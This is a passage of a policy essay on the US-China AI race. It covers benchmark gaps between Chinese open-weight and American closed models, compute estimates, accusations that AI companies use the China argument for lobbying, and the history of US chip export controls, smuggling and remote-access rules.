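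China's leaders could therefore decide to race much faster than they could catch up. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI, but that offers little assurance that China will not be racing in 2028. Even if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence will decide who dominates the world, China's leaders do not seem to have acted on that idea yet, which gives the United States more time than it would have against an equally determined rival.

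### How far behind the models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes an expert who thought in July 2026 that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was probably China's most capable model, open or closed.

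In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models.

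Other researchers have found larger gaps. Epoch AI tracks general ability and several narrower skills in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

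| Source | What it tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
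| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Part of the disagreement is about which skills count. Chinese models seem to be further behind at hacking than at the mix of tasks in a general index. Developers can also hold a skill back. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits (code that attacks a software flaw) before releasing it. Epoch AI's October result predates the model, but future tests of Moonshot's models could make Chinese companies look less capable at hacking than they are.

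Another probable cause of the difference between public and private benchmarks is that test questions on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on similar ones. A private test better shows how a model will handle new problems. If open-weight developers benefit more from public questions, the shorter estimates understate how far behind they are.

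The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, since it grows by a day every day until the next release. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4 and 93 days a month later, although neither model had changed. Moonshot had begun selling access on October 23, which would give a gap of 52 days by the same method.

On that first day, the company Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index, three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By December 4, the model trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Some of the wider gap may come from the index itself, whose tests differ between versions. Raschka used a separate index to avoid this problem.

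All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, which creates a larger uncertainty. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a Chinese model three months behind the public version is seven months behind the company. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies knows the true gap. This matters most if AI is speeding up AI research, because the models that help to build the next generation may be unreleased.

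### How far behind the chips are

The gap in compute is much larger. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images of its cooling equipment, which indicates how much power the computers can use. They used Huawei's sales to infer which chips the site probably contains. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

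The estimate for Horinger has a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the upper end would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

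Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use foreign chips and rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million would be about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. Comparing only the two countries' largest data centers or chipmakers therefore exaggerates the American advantage. Estimates of that advantage for the countries as a whole are lower. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, a little below Parrack's figure, and says American labs lead by six to nine months.

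China has much less compute but can still make models that are almost as good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry. One Chinese company can collect enough chips to train a strong model, but it is much harder for the country to find enough to run such models for hundreds of millions of people while also testing ideas for the next generation.

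### What the gap does to the argument

If compute matters most, China is far behind, and the United States could spend months on safety tests and still have several times as much computing capacity. This would weaken the case for haste but support the case for keeping the lead in chips, since that lead gives the United States time to be careful.

If the models matter most, China is close, and a delay looks more dangerous. But China would not necessarily overtake the United States after a three-month pause, because Raschka's three-month figure measures how long Chinese developers take to match a model that already exists. They can learn from that model's outputs and from knowing that its methods work. Neither would help them as much if they were in front, so their progress may slow. How much it would slow is unclear, since Chan credits Chinese labs with real innovations of their own.

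A model that is behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI had placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Epoch AI's October report found that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

The comparison to a race would be weaker if China were close behind but had other aims, because competitors in a race have the same goal and one's gain is the other's loss. If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, a slower American pursuit of AGI would not give it something it was trying to win. China would still "keep going", as Amodei says, and Beijing's response in September supports that prediction. But the AI it developed might threaten the United States much less than a Chinese superintelligence would.

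This difference would do little to protect people in China, because the AI+ Initiative covers public safety and law enforcement, neither of which requires AGI. If rulers ever replace soldiers with machines, China's lead in manufacturing robots could matter more to repression than how its language models rank.

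## The charge that the argument serves AI companies

China's published plans contain little about AGI, yet many American politicians describe a race to build it. Critics often attribute this talk of a race to AI companies, which profit from some of the policies politicians use it to justify.

The weak form of the charge is that companies use the democratic lead argument because it benefits them. The strong form is that few people would believe the argument if companies had not promoted it.

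A record of companies invoking China when they stood to gain is enough to support the weak form, especially if they worried less about China when doing so would have cost them money. The strong form needs evidence about the audience. It would be hard to defend if officials feared a race before companies began promoting the idea, or if people with nothing to gain reached the same view independently.

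### Privacy and antitrust

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used an early version of the argument while testifying to the Senate on April 10, 2018. The hearing was about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help. According to the transcript in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American companies must still be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

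Zuckerberg's written notes, which an Associated Press photographer photographed at the hearing, also included an answer in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. The timing fits the weak form of the charge, although Zuckerberg may have sincerely changed his mind about China.

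The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced the history of similar arguments up to early 2023. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that people worried about the power of American companies should remember that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. In 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills posed national security dangers. One of its objections was that a bill limiting mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals.

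Twelve former security officials then made much the same case in a letter to Congress. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise connected to large technology companies. Those ties make the letter weak evidence that independent experts agreed with the companies, though they don't refute its argument.

China was also a poor example of a country that left its technology companies alone. Around the same time, its regulators were fining Alibaba and Tencent for antitrust violations. They did not break up either company, so Sandberg was right in a narrow sense, but Chinese companies were not as free from regulation as the argument assumed. China had also been passing data protection laws when a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned in 2022 that a federal privacy bill could hurt American companies in a "global race with China".

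AI Now also found the argument being used to support requests for public money. The National Security Commission on AI had warned that a few large companies dominated American AI and that this threatened the country's competitiveness. One proposed remedy was a national research service that would give academics data and computing power. AI Now objected that the government would probably have to rent the computers from the same companies.

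Some officials shared the worry about China but rejected the companies' conclusion. In his July 2021 order on competition, President Joe Biden stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

### State laws, copyright and data centers

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents also made economic arguments. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* suggests that appeals to national security are especially effective in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill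 that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. The China argument was part of a successful campaign, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, according to Responsible Statecraft. The group's ads described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". In 2025 its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

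A year later, Kelly turned to the Americans who were trying to stop data centers in their towns. He wrote that Beijing could not build as much as the United States and was trying to persuade Americans to hold themselves back (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). Experts told Capelouto it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition. One of them, Samm Sacks, said Chinese state media usually exploit arguments Americans are already having. In *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026), Food & Water Watch complains that companies can dismiss any question about water or electricity prices as "helping China". The group campaigns against data centers, so it has its own reasons to say this, but Kelly's accusation is a good example of what it describes.

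Meta's conduct seems inconsistent with its group's ads. It gave away the Llama models that DeepSeek used to build some versions of R1. If a safety test in California threatens the American lead, giving Chinese developers a strong model for free should count as a threat too, even if, as Meta could argue, open American models also help the US compete with China by spreading American technology.

OpenAI has tied more requests to China than any other company discussed here. In March 2025 it answered the Trump administration's call for ideas on an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the plan could help democratic AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the response and found that every proposal invoked the country.

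One proposal was preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. Lehane wanted to exempt companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal program. He argued that states could enforce such rules more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

Lehane also asked the government to protect unlicensed AI training on copyrighted work as "fair use", the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of such work without permission. Authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI for training its models on their work this way. If Chinese developers could use all the data they wanted and American companies could not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

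For data centers, Lehane asked for tax credits, loans, guaranteed government purchases and faster permits, including exemptions from environmental review. He warned that without quick action, investors' money would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP".

As the copyright argument assumes, a rule that binds only American developers does put them at a disadvantage. But a company that may not take data for free can usually pay for a license, and the United States would fall behind only if licenses cost so much that they slowed its developers substantially. Lehane gave no estimate of that cost. He also conceded that DeepSeek's R1 was at best equal to several American models, which suggests that the United States could keep its lead despite some extra expense.

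The submission also mixed strategy with sales by dividing the world outside China into a "Total Addressable Market" and a "Serviceable Addressable Market", business terms for the customers a company could conceivably reach and those it can realistically serve. OpenAI had cited China to the government before. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

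### Election spending and paid influencers

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. The network, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). That October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an offshoot called Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar ad campaign for federal regulation in place of state regulation.

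WIRED reported in 2026 that a group with backers in the technology industry had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Such payments directly support the weak form of the charge. They also make it harder to tell how many people hold a view without being paid to express it.

Supporters of AI regulation have a rival network, Public First, to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in that year's primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost his primary.

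### Whether companies created the belief

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, makes the most detailed case that the technology industry promoted the race story to get the policies it wanted. Liu based much of Transformer's article on this historical study. The researchers follow the story from 2017 through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings, look at what the people telling it wanted from the government, and compare the story with China's actual policies and spending.

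They found that technology companies had cited the AI race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. For example, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, which he had urged America to build in the essay.

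A profit is weak evidence of bad faith, because someone who truly expected a race for superintelligence would probably invest in the same industries as Aschenbrenner's fund.

Some of the researchers have ties to one of the groups they describe. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The article discloses this and names the foundation as a funder of RAND and of CSET, a Washington think tank whose former staff helped create Biden's chip controls. It adds that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article still includes supporters of chip controls among the people who spread the race story, though these ties might have tempted the researchers to go easy on them.

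The study is strong evidence for the weak form of the charge but weaker evidence for the strong form, because a search for companies using the argument will find many of them whether or not they changed anyone's mind. The argument has also had influential believers who did not work for AI companies. Transformer cites a WIRED report that attributes the key work on the 2022 chip controls to a few researchers and officials. The controls went against the interests of Nvidia, the American company with the most to lose from them.

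Some politicians also made the argument early. Senator Ted Cruz warned about "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia in the fall of 2016, according to Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. That was before China published its national AI plan and about a year and a half before Zuckerberg's testimony. A literature review by He and Heeks likewise found that government officials and policy commentators were the main promoters of the "AI cold war" framing, because they saw AI as a matter of national security.

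Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Those actors include officials and researchers as well as companies. Still, much of the story came from people who worked in the AI industry or had recently left it, such as Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Cruz's 2016 warning, by contrast, was about losing an advantage in an important technology, and he could have said something similar about semiconductors or jet engines.

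Lobbyists think that mentioning China works. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor AI regulation change their position when he brings up China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks, the scholar who spoke to Capelouto, told Transformer. But the argument may work because officials already feared China. If so, companies mostly applied an existing fear to new subjects, such as copyright and state safety laws. Measuring how much companies changed officials' minds would require comparing officials they lobbied with similar officials they did not.

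Members of Congress also invoke the race with China for their own purposes. Mollenkamp describes Republicans using it to support coal power and looser permitting, and a Democrat, Gregory Meeks, using it to attack the Trump administration for selling chips to China. In a Brookings discussion, Edelman said that the race is not the motive for most American policy, and that people rely on it too much because it is simple. If he is right, some of these policies would have had support without appeals to the race.

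The public has been harder to persuade. In a RAND survey from the spring of 2025, only 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million on the November 2026 midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that they won the safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the super PACs had changed tactics by late October in response to a bipartisan backlash. Most of the Republicans they supported lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping to decide key races.

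Voters were weighing many other issues, so the results are a poor test of their views on China. They do show that the industry's spending did not make its agenda popular, which counts against the idea that companies can make the public believe whatever they pay to promote.

### The charge against Anthropic

Critics accuse Anthropic of using fear to promote regulation, and Meta and OpenAI of using it to prevent regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. The following month, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that people were using "dubious studies" to scare the public into regulating open-source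 models out of existence.

Both men had interests of their own. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Meta, Amazon, Palantir and xAI, and LeCun worked for a company that had built its AI strategy around open models. But their accusation describes a familiar way to profit from regulation. If safety testing costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $5 billion in sales and 50% from a startup with $10 million. The established company may accept the cost because it drives out competitors.

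How well the charge fits a proposal depends on which developers the proposal covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most startups would have been exempt. LeCun's version of the charge is harder to answer, because developers cannot control how a model is used once its weights are public, and a law that held them responsible for later misuse could make open release too risky. Anthropic keeps its best models closed and would gain if its open competitors disappeared.

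Karpf makes a more sympathetic version of the charge. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's proposals for pacing "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier lab, AI companies in democracies to accept common rules, and the United States to coordinate with China. According to Karpf, Amodei has consistently favored rules that would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already follows.

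Karpf's best objection concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Banks, however, admit supervisors because the law requires it and they fear large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators at AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned much less would be tempted to apply to the company they were checking. If investors in Anthropic matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on people with a stake in the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

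This is a good reason for the government to choose and pay the evaluators, but a weak reason to do without them. Karpf also exaggerates in presenting Amodei as just wanting the industry to regulate itself, since in July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Karpf could reply that a company can shape a mandatory rule as easily as a voluntary one. He would prefer that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, use its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

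Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, responded favorably to Amodei's plan. Their support makes it less likely that the plan would help only Anthropic. But all three run companies at or near the frontier and could benefit if a slowdown made it harder for anyone else to catch up.

### Who gains from which policy

Nvidia has one of the clearest financial interests in the debate. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that American licensing rules for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, led the company to take a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold inventory. Nvidia opposes the controls and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stricter controls, according to Transformer.

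Judging by what these companies sell, the main policies that people defend by pointing to China would affect them roughly as follows:

| Policy | Companies likely to gain | Companies likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Anthropic, OpenAI and other American developers, which would face weaker Chinese competitors; Huawei, which could win Nvidia's Chinese customers | Nvidia and AMD; Chinese developers |
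| Bans on Chinese models | American developers, especially those selling cheaper models | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot; American companies that build on Chinese models, such as Airbnb |
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta and startups that operate in many states | Safety auditors; developers that already meet strict state rules and would lose that advantage |
| Mandatory safety testing | Anthropic and others that already do extensive testing; companies that sell tests | Startups with few safety staff; developers of open-weight models |
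| Public support for data centers | Nvidia; OpenAI; cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon | Businesses that would pay more for electricity |

AI companies don't all have the same interests in these policies. Anthropic and Nvidia have opposite interests in chip controls, but both would gain from more data centers. OpenAI would probably gain from every policy in the table except mandatory testing, which could hurt it by slowing its releases or help it by burdening smaller competitors more. Someone who rejected every policy that enriched an AI company would have to oppose both chip controls, which help Anthropic, and lifting them, which would help Nvidia.

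Governments can have a financial interest too. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. A government that earns money from each sale is a less reliable judge of whether the sale is safe.

### When a company argues against its own interest

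One way to test whether a company means what it says about China is to check whether it urges policies that would cost it money. The test helps in deciding how much weight to give the company's word, but it doesn't show whether the company is right.

Most of the positions AI companies have taken match their commercial interests. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for continued chip controls on China, which cost it little, and for a reading of copyright law that would save it a lot of money. Nvidia's view of chip controls fits its interest in selling chips. Anthropic's view also fits its interests, since the controls hold back Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Readers cannot tell from that statement alone whether he would say the same if Anthropic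 made chips.

At the same event, Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, disagreed with Amodei about selling American technology abroad. But she said that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", although AMD makes such chips and could otherwise sell them to China. The concession is modest, since the controls were already in place, but it deserves more weight than a statement that served AMD's interests.

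Anthropic's treatment of Chinese-owned customers is a better test of its sincerity. It already barred customers in China from using Claude, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by Chinese companies. It said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could help Chinese developers copy its models. In February 2026, Amodei said that cutting off companies linked to the CCP had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If the figure is right, the sacrifice was substantial, since Anthropic's sales were running at about $5 billion a year when it announced the wider ban.

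The ban also served Anthropic's interests by making distillation harder. But to prevent distillation, the company could have cut off only Chinese AI developers and kept selling to, say, a Chinese-owned shipping firm in Singapore. Banning customers based on ownership gave up more revenue. Anthropic also acted alone, so the customers it turned away could go to its competitors. A law binding every American developer would have spared it that disadvantage, so the ban is stronger evidence of sincerity than asking for such a law would have been.

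Anthropic may have hoped that the ban would win it goodwill in Washington, where it was seeking government work. Any goodwill it won did not last. Less than six months later, Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk.

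## Keeping chips and models from authoritarian states

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers applies only to its own models. Since 2022 the US government has tried to deny China the chips that every AI developer needs. Of all the policies defended with the democratic lead argument, this one follows from it most directly. If democracies need a lead in AI and the lead comes from compute, they have a reason not to sell compute to their main rival. The policy can work only if Washington can control where the chips go and China cannot soon replace them with its own.

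### Why governments control chips

AI developers need data, skilled researchers, algorithms and chips. Governments have trouble withholding the first three, because much of the training data is on the public internet and researchers publish their methods and change jobs. Chips are easier to withhold because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, can watch a few sellers instead of millions of programmers.

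Developers need chips for research as well as for training and running models. Anthropic argues that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner, and that clever methods therefore cannot simply replace missing chips.

Export controls on chips work slowly, because chips already in China keep running for years. Officials can count chips in principle, but smuggling is attractive because a single AI server can cost several hundred thousand dollars and fit in the back of a van.

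### How the controls work

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Since 2023, companies have needed a license to send China any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The limit is lower for chips with high performance for their area, so that sellers cannot avoid the rule by replacing a large chip with several small ones.

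Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay just within the rules. The October 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them to train V3, the base model for R1. A year later BIS closed that loophole with rules described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then made the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model can respond to users, so the H20 was much better for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

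BIS may review a license application under a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost always refuse, or judge each case on its merits. It also considers who owns the buyer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sellers need a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, a requirement that dates from November 2023.

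TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. American export controls apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC must still find out who its customers really are. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei processor and found silicon from TSMC, which had apparently made it for a different Chinese company. BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and a November 2026 rule left manufacturers fewer ways to do so.

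The Netherlands and Japan control many of the machines that China would need to make such chips itself. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and the Dutch government has not let it ship one to China. In 2023, under American pressure, both countries also restricted exports of some less advanced equipment. These restrictions are expensive for their companies. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

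### American policy since 2022

The Biden administration tightened its original controls in 2023 and again in 2024. In its last days, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

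The Trump administration stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow H20 sales in return for part of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. According to a notice in the Federal Register, a company may not ship more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. It must also show that the sales will not take factory capacity from chips for American buyers.

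These conditions protected American customers from shortages but did little to limit what China could do with the chips it received. In any case, Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under license and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the government began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

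In the meantime, BIS (2026) had announced a rule on remote access to chips, which it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. BIS does not usually credit its own rules to others, and there had been open disagreement in the administration over chip sales. The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt. The government still has some power over models without the control on weights, since in June 2026 it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of the company's models.

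By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed it:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of advanced chips abroad or monitor their inventory.
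- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to align their own controls.

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission. Machines already there need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing could reduce their chip production, which a ban on new sales would not affect.

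### Smuggling

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The charges have not been proven in court, but the size of the alleged scheme suggests that smuggling goes beyond small quantities of chips.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a paper for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there.

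That figure is less damning than it sounds, because Taiwan records where it sends a server while China records where the server was made. A server that passes through Malaysia on its way to China therefore counts only in China's total. The records also include ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Prices are better evidence, since servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. From such records, Nanos and colleagues estimate that at least $11 billion worth of AI servers reached China in 2026. However, high prices cannot show whether a particular shipment was illegal, and outsiders cannot check all of SemiAnalysis's estimates because it sells some of the data behind them.

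Huang also spoke against his company's interest when he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he denied knowingly selling to smugglers, and that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Huang pointed out that Nvidia sells to server makers, who sell to data centers, who may rent to others, so Nvidia often does not know who ends up using its chips.

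The Chip Security Act is meant to help with this problem. One way to track a chip is to have a computer at a known location send it a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Industry groups opposed the bill, but Newsroom America relays an *MIT Technology Review* report that Nvidia privately told the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, that tracking was feasible. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install tracking software. Tracking can reveal that a chip has left Malaysia, but not that a company in Beijing is using a chip that is still there.

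### Rented chips

Chinese developers can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that American law did not apply to this practice because it covered chip sales but not remote access.

The November rule was meant to close this gap. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, well under half the number of H800s that DeepSeek said it used for V3. Data centers that are linked to share work count as one. Those that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027,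 to get a license or stop.

The rule has already had an effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

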